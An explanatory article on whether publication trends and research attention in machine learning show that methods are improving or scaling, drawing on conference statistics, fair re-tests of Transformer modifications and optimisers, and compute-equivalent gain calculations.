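# Research Attention and Publication Trends as Evidence of Progress in Machine Learning

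## What research attention is and why it might indicate progress

Research attention is the effort and interest that a research community gives a topic. Analysts cannot observe effort directly, so they look at papers, keywords, citations, conference talks and awards. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, offers plenty of this evidence because its researchers publish quickly and mostly in the open.

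Many people also infer from the traces which methods are advancing. A method is a technique such as reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. A system is a trained model that combines many methods. Capability progress is improvement in what systems can do, measured by their performance on tasks. A rising paper count shows that more people are writing about a method, but inferring capability progress from it requires a further argument. That argument depends on which papers conferences accept, which trace an analyst counts, and what drives both paper counts and performance.

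### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning researchers often post a paper on the open archive arXiv as a preprint, a version that no referee has checked, and also submit it to a conference. Conferences serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other sciences. Researchers sort their arXiv papers into subject categories, and computer science had 40 when the British innovation foundation Nesta analysed the archive for *Is AI eating software?* More than half of the papers at one leading conference in 2017 were also on arXiv, so the archive was already a broad but incomplete record of the field.

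In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) chose five conferences as the field's primary venues. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) take work from the whole field. The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) covers language, and the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) covers images. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 2,445 accepted main-track papers across the five in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025.

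Review is double-blind, so referees do not learn who wrote a paper and authors do not learn who judged it. Anonymity is limited, however, since the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook lets authors post a preprint under their own names and only forbids referees to search for it. Referees grade quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and add an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair, a senior researcher who handles a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and settles the decision with a more senior chair. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets rejected authors choose whether to make theirs public. ICLR makes all submissions public, including rejected ones, so an analyst can count interest in a topic before referees have filtered the papers. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) did this in *Learning representations of learning representations* with 24,445 ICLR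 submissions from 2017 to 2024.

Whether acceptance is a sign of progress depends on what referees reward. The NeurIPS handbook has separate contribution types for theory and for negative results, where the main contribution is to understand why something fails. It also tells area chairs that new approaches cannot match the best existing results at first. Acceptance therefore certifies a sound and interesting contribution. A paper that explains why a method fails adds one to that method's paper count, just as a paper that improves it does. Fashion may also affect acceptance, and the handbook says that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". González-Márquez and Kobak, however, found no systematic difference in acceptance between subfields at ICLR, though their comparison could miss a bias within a subfield or one that keeps people from submitting.

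NeurIPS and ICLR accept roughly a quarter of submissions. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%. NeurIPS had received 9,467 submissions in 2020. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. The ICLR total includes 5,042 papers that their authors withdrew and 779 that the chairs rejected without full review. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the rate was 39%.

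Conferences then grade accepted papers. Most become posters, which the authors explain to passers-by in a large hall. A smaller group become spotlights, a distinction whose format varies by conference, and a very small group become orals, which the authors present as talks. Committees also give awards to a handful of papers. For NeurIPS 2025, a CSPaper forum user called root posted figures of 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals, which add up to the official total. For 2024, the conference-statistics site Paper Copilot lists 3,648 posters, 326 spotlights and 61 orals in its *nips statistics*. Orals held steady at about 1.5% of accepted papers, while spotlights rose from 8% to 13%. A topic could therefore collect many more spotlights in 2025 than in 2024 with no change in how referees regarded it. Selection is also noisy, as a later section describes.

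### The traces that analysts count

In what follows, a highlight is a paper that a conference singles out as a spotlight, an oral or an award winner.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paper count | How many papers on a topic appeared in a period | Growth of the field as a whole |
| Topic share | Papers on the topic divided by all papers in the same collection and period | Whether the topic's own output rose or fell |
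| Keywords | The terms that authors or software attach to a paper | Work on the same method under another name |
| Citations | How often later papers refer to a paper | The reason for the reference, and anything very recent |
| Highlights | What referees and chairs thought worth singling out | Papers whose importance became clear later |

In a field that grows this fast, a topic's paper count can rise even when its share of papers does not. A topic with a constant 2% of the papers at the five conferences would have gone from about 49 papers in 2017 to about 396 in 2025. *RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines research attention as a distribution, the share of a field's papers that goes to each direction within it. A paper that belongs to two directions counts as half a paper in each.

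A topic's share of papers depends on which papers are counted as belonging to it, and researchers usually decide that by keyword. At the same conferences in 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,720 papers whose extracted keywords contained the phrase "language model", but about 1,296 under the narrower label "large language models". González-Márquez and Kobak used author-supplied keywords to sort ICLR papers into 45 classes and could label only 53.4% of them.

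Citation counts and paper counts can move in opposite directions. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 911 ACL papers for 2023 and 864 for 2024, a fall of 5%, but the citation figures listed alongside them rose from 80,032 to 93,298.

Some analysts combine the measures. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies topics from more than 100,000 papers as emerging, booming, mature or declining, based on the growth in papers over two years and the papers' average publication year. It also calculates an impact score that gives citations a weight of 0.6 and paper numbers a weight of 0.4. Neither the classification nor the score includes task performance, so a method may work as well as ever even if its topic is labelled "declining" because researchers are publishing less on it.

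Other studies try to correct for volume. *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026), a study of artificial intelligence in music, compares the number of technical papers on a task with the number expected from its total volume. If 40% of all papers in a year are technical and a task has 50 papers, the expected number is 20, so a task with 26 has drawn more technical work than its popularity explains. The study also measures how long each task takes to adopt a frontier method once it enters the field. This comes closer to measuring what researchers believe works, though it still measures their choices.

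### Popular, improving, scaling

People who cite publication trends often slide between three claims.

A topic is popular when it takes a large or growing share of research attention. Papers alone can establish this. How much attention a topic gets and whether that attention is growing need to be stated separately. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, for example, reinforcement learning lost first place among topics to large language models during 2024, although its own numbers were still growing.

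A method is improving when it makes the systems that use it perform better on tasks than earlier systems did. The results in papers are evidence of this, but the number of papers is not. A method can be popular because it is hard to get working and many groups are trying to fix it. It can also lose popularity without getting worse. González-Márquez and Kobak describe how generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to spot the fakes, became less popular at ICLR as diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, became more popular. Generative adversarial networks had not become less capable, but researchers had found a method they preferred.

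A method is scaling when its results keep improving as computing power, data or model size grows. Testing this means running the method at several sizes, so one paper that trains the same method at four sizes gives more evidence about scaling than a hundred papers at one size. A method can improve without scaling, because a better training recipe may raise its score at today's computing budget but gain nothing from ten times the computing power. A method that scales may also not be popular, because few groups can afford the large runs, and those that can may not publish them.

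### Four ways attention and capability could be related

Suppose an analyst has good measures of both attention and capability, and both have risen. Four explanations are possible, and they predict different patterns over time.

Attention may produce progress, because when more people work on a method, they try more variants, find errors and share code. If so, a topic's share of research should rise before task performance improves, since research takes time, and progress on a method should slow after researchers abandon it. The main doubt is that additional attention may bring diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues cite 2020 work by economists to support the point that growing research effort does not necessarily make research more productive, and a 2021 study that associates larger publication volumes with slower turnover of a field's central ideas. If that holds in machine learning, the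 predicted pattern should be clearest for small topics, where one more group is a large addition to the total effort.

Progress may attract attention. If so, performance should jump first, then the topic's share of papers should rise, and the number of papers should keep growing for a while after results have flattened. Diffusion models seem to fit this pattern at first sight. Khanbayov and Kurban count almost no papers before 2021, about 128 in 2022 after an influential 2020 paper, 757 in 2023 and 2,101 in 2025. But timing can mislead. Nesta noticed a bump in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) on arXiv in 2012 and linked it to that year's famous paper on image recognition. That paper appeared at a conference in December, so most of the year's preprints can hardly have been responses to it.

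Research attention and capability may both be driven by a third factor, such as money or compute (the number of calculations used to train or run a model). Either can improve systems and also support more researchers, who write more papers. If so, attention and capability should rise together, other methods that received the same money should rise too, and the link should vanish once an analyst compares cases with equal compute. Khanbayov and Kurban think their growth figures fit rising investment, a larger community and easier publishing, but they decline to name a cause. Under this explanation, the order of events can mislead because conference papers are slow to appear. NeurIPS, which meets in December, treats work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous with submissions. Extra compute could improve a system in spring and lead to papers in the proceedings at the end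 of the year. The papers would then seem to follow the capability, although neither had influenced the other.

Or the two may be unrelated. Nearly everything in machine learning has grown since 2017, and two series that both grow will look alike on a chart. In that case the levels rise together, but unusually fast growth in one series in a given year is not evidence of fast growth in the other.

The explanations can also be true at the same time. A good result attracts researchers, who then improve the method, so growth in attention alternately follows and precedes progress.

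An invented method shows how little a rising curve settles.

| Year | Topic share | Score on a fixed test | Compute of largest training run (year 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 44 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 52 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 63 | 27 |
| 5 | 5.5% | 70 | 81 |

The share took off in year 3 and the largest gain in score, 11 points, came in year 4, which could mean that attention produces progress. It could also mean the reverse, because the yearly gain in score had already doubled in year 3, from 4 points to 8, before the share made its biggest jumps. A third possibility is that compute drove the gains and the papers did not, since compute tripled every year and the score rose by an average of 7.5 points per tripling. Four yearly changes may be too few to show anything, and more years of the same smooth growth would not help much. If compute stood still in year 6 while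 the share kept climbing, a stalled score would be strong evidence against the view that attention produces progress.

### Who relies on this evidence

The four explanations matter differently to the people who use publication trends.

Research attention could give forecasters an early signal of which methods will matter, even if it does not cause progress, provided that it reliably comes first. Khanbayov and Kurban list topics to watch over 2026–2028, including reasoning, agents and world models (models that predict how an environment will change). Their list concerns future papers, so using it to forecast capability also requires evidence that links papers to later capability gains. Predicting papers is itself hard. Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's model GPT-6-sol whether a research direction's share of papers would rise or fall over the next half-year. Without search, it was right 53%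 of the time, against 50% for guessing. Across the models they tested, search improved or worsened such forecasts only slightly.

Funders need the strongest reading, because funding a method to speed up its development makes sense only if additional attention produces progress. A funder who adds money to a topic because it is crowded may be paying for work that responds to a result somebody else has already achieved.

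Policy analysts often need to know only where research is happening, and papers measure that almost directly. Nesta studied where deep learning research was spreading and which countries were gaining. It found that almost 20% of the 2017 papers in its arXiv sample had a substantial deep learning component. Nesta acknowledged that its coverage may be uneven, because researchers in some countries may post fewer preprints.

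Researchers choosing a topic may draw opposite conclusions from the same attention curves. A rising share can mean an active community with shared tools, or too many rivals on the same problem. Xue and colleagues built their database partly for such planning. Conference organisers also use attention to choose what to teach. For its 2026 education track, NeurIPS (2026) invited proposals on ideas that had underpinned many papers at top conferences over the past year. Popularity is the right test of what newcomers should learn in order to read the literature, whether or not an idea is still improving.

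## Deciding what would show that a method is advancing

To find out whether a popular method is also improving or scaling, an analyst has to compare the paper counts with some outcome other than publications, and should choose that outcome before looking at the counts. The many candidates include a test score, a speed-up, and use in a well-known model, and each has several versions. Suppose an analyst who has already seen a rising curve tries ten independent outcomes that have no real connection with the topic, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to fit the curve. The chance that at least one seems to fit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% if the analyst had named a single outcome in advance.

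A usable outcome has five parts: the method, the older method it competes with, the task, the amount of compute, and the size of gain that would count. Changing just one of them can turn a large gain into a small one.

### Tests score systems, and the question is about methods

A test scores a whole system, and the method under study is only one part of it. One example comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place images of the same thing close together, so that a search with one photograph returns others of the same bird or car. A widely cited 2017 paper paired its new method with a network called ResNet50 and claimed huge gains over rivals that had used another network, GoogleNet. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested both networks on a standard set of bird photographs without any metric learning. ResNet50's first match was correct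 48.7% of the time and GoogleNet's 41.1%, so much of the claimed gain probably came from the network.

Researchers isolate a method's effect with an ablation, in which they train the same system with and without the method and keep everything else the same. This gives a cleaner answer, but only for that system. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several improvements to language models (programs that learn to predict text) one at a time. They multiplied the separate gains to predict that a model with all the improvements would need 21.7 times less compute than an older design, but the model they built needed 7.9 times less. The gains overlapped, so a method's contribution depends on what the system already contains.

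Whether a method appears to be advancing also depends on the score used to judge it. Language-model researchers often compare methods by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, because it is precise and takes little computing to measure. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to work out how much each word should draw on every other word. One change, sigmoid attention, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on twelve standard language tests by 16 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues saw this mismatch only when they changed the output of attention, so loss can still serve for other comparisons, but an analyst who relies on it should say so beforehand.

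Leaderboards rank whole systems rather than individual methods, and a later section covers their other faults. An analyst can get more direct evidence about a method by checking whether fair re-tests reproduce its published gain, how the gain changes with the amount of compute, and whether the strongest models whose developers describe their methods use it.

### Whether the published gain survives a fair re-test

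Researchers who propose a method tend to tune it more than they tune its rivals. Tuning means choosing the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the model. If only the new method gets good settings, it can score higher than its rivals without being a better method.

Musgrave and colleagues found an extreme case in metric learning. Many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and close to 50% over the triplet loss, both methods from 2006. The researchers re-ran fourteen methods from 2006 to 2019 on three sets of photographs. They used the same network and image processing for every method and ran 50 rounds of automated search for each method's best settings. They kept the test images out of the search, whereas most earlier papers had used them to choose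 settings. Then they trained each method ten times with its best settings and averaged the results.

The steep rise in published accuracy nearly disappeared. With four trained models pooled, the 2006 contrastive loss made the correct first match on the bird photographs 68.1% of the time, more often than any later method. On photographs of cars it scored 81.8% against 85.5% for the best method, and on photographs of products 73.1% against 76.2%. There had been some progress, but nothing close to a doubling. Some of the low scores for the old methods seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the information in each batch of images and set one parameter of the triplet loss to 1 when the best value was near 0.1. Most later papers copied the low numbers without rerunning the old methods.

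In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-implemented more than 40 published modifications to the Transformer in one codebase. Their standard model had 223 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they tried to match each variant to it in either parameter count or number of calculations. They trained every variant on web text, adapted it to three language tasks, and separately trained it to translate English into German. They kept the hyperparameters fixed across variants, arguing that a truly useful change should not need special settings.

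Narang and colleagues found that most of the modifications they tested brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, such as SwiGLU, a different formula inside each layer, and RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep a layer's numbers in range. Other helpful ones added parameters or ran more slowly, and some came from the same codebase used for the test. Gains in this last group call for caution because they may depend on details of the code that a paper does not mention.

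Fixed settings may have handicapped the methods that did worse, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They tested only one of dozens of methods this way. They also asked the inventors of twelve techniques whether the reimplementations were correct, and all six who replied said they were.

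A test with fixed settings shows how a method performs when added to an existing system, while a test with equal tuning shows how well it can perform once people have learned to use it. A method that needs careful tuning can fail the first test and pass the second, so an analyst needs to decide which test should define advancing.

Zhao and colleagues repeated Narang's experiment with newer modifications and larger models. They tested 19 modifications (they count 20, including the unmodified model) on Transformers with 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and settings. They also trained the unmodified model from three random starting points to see how much its score varied by chance, and concluded that a claimed gain of less than about half a percentage point could be luck.

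Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt and seven made no detectable difference. But 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Under a stricter threshold corrected for this, two improvements remained significant. Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters, and one of the two, HybridNorm, broke down partway through training in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, had gained 0.9 percentage points at the smaller size.

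The strict threshold probably also discarded some real gains. All seven promising changes that completed training at 3 billion parameters stayed ahead of the unmodified model, including six that had missed the threshold or had never looked significant. Their order changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. The order means little because most of the larger models had only one run each, but the consistent improvement over the unmodified model is stronger evidence.

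Optimisers have had the most thorough recent re-tests. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the default for language models, and papers proposing alternatives commonly claim that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about 0.5 billion parameters, they tuned each optimiser's hyperparameters one at a time until no further change helped.

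Much of the reported speedup came from comparing new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Tuning only AdamW's learning rate, in a recipe that many of these papers had used for comparison, made it up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based optimisers such as Muon and SOAP, which adjust whole blocks of parameters together, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse late in training, so stopping a comparison early can give the wrong result.

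A second careful benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), also reports extensive tuning but produced a different ranking, in which AdEMAMix and MARS, which smooth out noise in the training signal, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. That benchmark's best-tuned runs used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while Wen and colleagues' used at least 400,000. Noise is worse in small batches, so smoothing helps more there.

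That explanation is plausible, but *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that AdEMAMix and MARS worked particularly well at large batch sizes in the rival benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with an advantage confined to small ones. Wen and colleagues' other explanation is that the rival benchmark carried learning rates over from small models to larger ones and left some of them untuned. Both benchmarks support the narrower claim that some alternatives beat AdamW, and that which one wins depends on the set-up. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* also reports on a more demanding test, the AlgoPerf competition, in which an optimiser has to succeed on nine different training tasks with a single set of hyperparameters.

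Re-tests guard well against inflated claims, but they cover few methods and come late. Musgrave and colleagues published theirs fourteen years after the contrastive loss appeared. The researchers also choose which methods to include, and Zhao and colleagues describe their set as neither complete nor random. Expense also limits re-tests. *ARO* (2026), which proposes a new optimiser and tests it on models of up to 8 billion parameters, describes exhaustive tuning as prohibitively expensive for long training runs of large models. Fair re-tests therefore tend to use small models, and a method that helps only in large models will do badly in them. Zhao and colleagues found that a version of attention residuals, which the developers of the Kimi models proposed in 2026 for much larger systems, lowered performance by 6 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters. They acknowledge that some methods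 that failed in their tests might become useful in models larger than they could test.

### Whether the gain holds or grows with compute

To compare gains at different sizes, researchers need a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same performance. A gain of 3 means the new method matches the old one with a third of the compute. The following invented example compares two new methods with the same old one, with compute in arbitrary units.

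| Score to reach | Compute, old method | Compute, method P | Gain of P | Compute, method Q | Gain of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| 50 | 180 | 60 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 600 | 3 | 200 | 9 |

All three methods scale, but Q scales best. A university group with 18 units would see a threefold gain from P and none from Q, so it would reasonably write papers about P. A company with 1,800 units would find Q three times as good as P. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same contrast using a line that plots capability against the logarithm of compute. Progress like P's moves the line up, and progress like Q's makes it steeper.

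The mathematics is short. In language models, the part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of compute, so that it equals A × C^(−α), where C is compute and A and α are constants for each method. Setting the old and new methods' losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new),

where C is the compute the old method uses. If the two methods have the same exponent α, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every size. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows without limit as C grows.

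Gundlach and colleagues estimated these exponents for a major recent change of method in language modelling, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. The LSTM, a leading design before the Transformer appeared in 2017, is a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory. The researchers trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the fitted curves to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 gives about a 77-fold gain in compute efficiency.

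The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. In the formula, these make the gain grow as C to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one with 2017-style components had nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. The intervening years of refinements to the activation functions, normalisation, encoding of word order and learning-rate schedule brought a modest gain that was about the same at every size. Most individual refinements saved less than half the compute.

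Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 2023, when a notable model took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. They estimated that the improvements they considered had together made training 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM. Switching to the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training data accounted for another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes account for 88% of the total gain.

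These figures conflict with earlier work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to published results, estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and judged the contribution of changing exponents to be negligible. But that contribution is hard to detect in published models, because newer methods nearly always came with more compute and the two gains are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues used a better design, varying method and compute separately, but they tested tiny models and extrapolated about 100,000-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, their total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats it as conclusively shown that a single multiplier for algorithmic progress is wrong, because most such progress has favoured large scales.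 The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers make that likely, but the extrapolation is too large for them to be conclusive.

The gain also depends on the old method used for comparison. Many current models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers train such models with ever more compute, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but the same models' gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2. To judge whether mixture of experts is advancing, an analyst should therefore compare it with the best current alternative and keep that comparison fixed.

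Gains can also shrink as models grow, as the lead of matrix-based optimisers over AdamW did in experiments by Wen and colleagues. Some of that fall could come from imperfect hyperparameters, because at 1.2 billion parameters the researchers extrapolated them from smaller models.

The tuning problem from re-tests is harder here. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap. The measure is also undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, because no amount of compute is enough. It counts only training calculations, so it misses methods that make training more stable or let hardware run faster. Loss on raw text also cannot show the value of methods that teach a trained model to follow instructions or to reason. For those, an analyst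 has to choose a task and ask how much extra compute the older approach would need to match the result.

### Whether the strongest documented models use the method

Mistakes are expensive for developers of leading models, so their choice of a method is evidence that it works at full size. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in two open models from 2024, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek. He chose these models because they were the best open models when they appeared and their developers had described the training in detail. He included innovations the developers had implemented, whether or not they were highly cited. He covered only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text.

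Barnett's catalogue overlaps with the earlier re-tests. SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which helped in Narang's 2021 experiments, are both in Llama 3. Mixture-of-experts designs also did well in those experiments, and DeepSeek-V3 uses one. A re-test at 223 million parameters therefore identified several methods that developers later used in far larger models. But GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, is not in the catalogue, even though it did almost equally well in 2021 and Zhao and colleagues could not tell the two apart in 2026. Adoption shows that a method was good enough to use, but developers may have chosen it over a near-equal rival out of habit.

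Barnett's list also contains methods that would count as failures if advancing meant scoring higher on accuracy. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of calculations to develop. Many of the methods on the list perform the same mathematics more efficiently or divide it among many chips, which makes a model cheaper or quicker to train but no more accurate.

For the other 27, Barnett estimated how much compute the original papers' experiments used. It ranged from about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to nearly 4 × 10²³, and rose about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, about half of all 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model GPT-2. Small experiments can therefore produce methods used in large models. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the first paper on each method. Later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large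 model may have used much more compute, and so may all the unpublished failed attempts.

A documented model provides a partial and somewhat biased list of innovations. Barnett notes that developers are more likely to cite their own work, and DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3. He marks only five of the 36 as common to both models, among them the Transformer, AdamW and byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into fragments. He also leaves out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, and closed models, whose methods are secret and which need separate treatment. The list doesn't include how much each innovation improved performance. Because researchers choose which methods to adopt, the fashions that influence conference papers can also influence adoption, so it is less independent of research attention than a re-test is.

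Whether new optimisers count as advancing depends on the bar an analyst sets. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both used AdamW, despite years of papers claiming that alternatives were up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues name one exception among the large models of 2025, Kimi K2, whose developers used a variant of Muon. On this evidence, matrix-based optimisers were a real but modest improvement, with one prominent adopter and a lead that shrank as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters. An analyst who had required any speedup over a well-tuned AdamW would conclude that the method was advancing, but one who had required a 1.5-times speedup at a billion parameters would not.

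## Counting the papers on a method

After choosing an outcome that would show that a method is advancing, an analyst needs to measure how much attention the method received, so that the two can be compared. Calculating the method's topic share involves choosing a collection and a denominator, defining the topic, sorting the papers, checking the sorting by hand and reporting how uncertain the result is. Any of these steps can change the result by more than the trend itself. At the same five conferences in 2025, reinforcement learning's share was 3.0% or 6.1%, depending only on which labels count as reinforcement learning.

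Most of the numbers below come from Khanbayov and Kurban, who collected 80,814 accepted papers from 2017 to 2025. They published every paper's topic labels, so other researchers can check or redo the count.

### Choosing the collection

Accepted papers are the easiest to collect because conferences publish full lists of them. These lists reflect the referees' choices as well as the authors' interests. Counting submissions removes the referees' influence, but ICLR is unusual among the leading conferences in making all of its submissions public. González-Márquez and Kobak saw no sign that decisions there favoured particular subfields, so a topic's share of ICLR's accepted papers is probably close to its share of submissions.

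The public records of NeurIPS can be misleading because they omit most rejected papers. Paper Copilot lists a total of 15,671 papers for NeurIPS 2024 and 5,526 for 2025, but the 2025 total covers only public papers, so the difference doesn't mean that submissions fell by 65%. Of the 5,526 papers listed for 2025, 5,275 were accepted, which gives an acceptance rate of 95%. The official rate was about 25%.

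arXiv is wider and faster than any conference, though authors decide whether to post there. A young topic may be easier to spot on arXiv, since Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that leaving out workshops may undercount topics that first appear there. A fixed set of conferences is better for comparing one year with another, because the rules for entering the collection change less.

An analyst should compare any collection's yearly totals with another source before looking at topics. Khanbayov and Kurban say their collection includes only main-track papers, not workshops or Findings, the companion volumes for papers that miss the main programme. But they count 3,113 ACL papers in 2023 and 2,755 in 2024, while *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* lists 911 and 864. The smaller figures may omit short papers, but the larger ones probably include material from outside the main track.

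Gaps at either end of a collection are especially misleading. Xue and colleagues collected 104,482 papers from 22 conferences. For the group that contains NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two smaller conferences, they have 264 papers from 2020 and 4,703 from 2021. Khanbayov and Kurban count 3,665 papers in 2020 at the three large conferences alone, so Xue and colleagues' collection is missing nearly all of the group's papers from that year. A topic common at those conferences would seem to surge in 2021.

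The last year has a similar gap. Xue and colleagues count 7,317 papers from that group for 2023 and 7,269 for 2025, but the three large conferences alone grew by 86% over those two years in Khanbayov and Kurban's count. A machine learning topic that kept a constant share of these conferences would show no growth in Xue and colleagues' data. Their "declining" labels depend partly on growth over those two years, so some of them may come from missing papers.

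*CS-PaperSum* (Liu, Vats and He, 2025) covers 31 computer science conferences and has 18,461 papers for 2023 but only 520 for 2024. An analyst should drop a final year this incomplete, or compare only the conferences that are complete in every year.

The latest usable year for NeurIPS is 2025. NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 decisions for 24 September, but as of 4 December it does not seem to have published a main-track total or a count by topic. An analyst will also have to decide which papers to count for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) announced that the December meeting would include 88 papers from three journals, alongside the main track and a separate track for evaluations and datasets. Those 88 papers passed review at a journal, so any collection that also covers the journals would include them twice.

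### Choosing the denominator

The denominator has to be the number of papers the analyst searched for the topic. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 1,053 papers with the keyword "Large Language Models", apparently among all 19,809 submissions, or 5.3%. Dividing by the 5,343 accepted papers instead would give 19.7%. The analyst also has to decide whether to count the 5,096 submissions that authors later withdrew. Withdrawn papers are evidence of interest in a topic, so they belong in a measure of attention, but an analyst who pools several conferences may count the same paper several times as its authors resubmit it.

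Dividing a method's paper count by the total number of papers can remove most of its apparent growth. Khanbayov and Kurban count 138 reinforcement learning papers in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, an 8.7-fold rise. The total number of papers at the five conferences rose 8.1-fold over the same years, from 2,445 to 19,800. Reinforcement learning's share therefore rose only from about 5.6% to about 6.1%, and nearly all the growth in its paper count came from the growth of the conferences.

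The number of papers on a method can rise while its share of the total falls. Papers on diffusion models rose 24%, from 1,696 in 2024 to 2,101 in 2025. The total number of papers rose 38%, so the share on diffusion models fell from 11.8% to 10.6%.

A pooled share can also change because the mix of conferences changes. In 2025, 9.2% of papers at ICLR and NeurIPS were on reinforcement learning, against 3.4% at the other three conferences. ICLR and NeurIPS supplied 36% of the collection in 2017 and 45% in 2025. If the 2025 papers had come from the conferences in their 2017 proportions, reinforcement learning's share would have been about 5.5%, slightly below its 2017 level. The collection may contain surplus ACL papers, which would make the 3.4% too low, so the adjusted figure could be somewhat higher. Even so, the changing mix could account for the whole half-point rise in reinforcement learning's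 pooled share. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the share at each conference and averaging them with the same weights every year.

### Defining the topic

Counting the papers on a topic requires a written rule for which papers qualify, clear enough that two people applying it to the same paper would usually agree. For reinforcement learning, the rule has to say whether to include related methods such as imitation learning, in which a program copies examples of good behaviour. It also has to say whether a paper must study the method or may simply use it. A paper that uses reinforcement learning to improve a translation program is evidence that the method has spread, but it may contribute nothing to the method itself.

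The rule has its largest effect on language models. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,720 papers with the phrase "language model", or 18.8% of the total, and 1,296 under the single label "large language models", or 6.5%. The phrase also matches related terms such as "vision-language models", which handle both pictures and text. The broad count is useful for measuring how far language modelling has spread, while the narrow one is closer to the number of papers presented as being about large language models. Either count is valid, but it would be wrong to compare the broad count for one topic with the narrow count for another.

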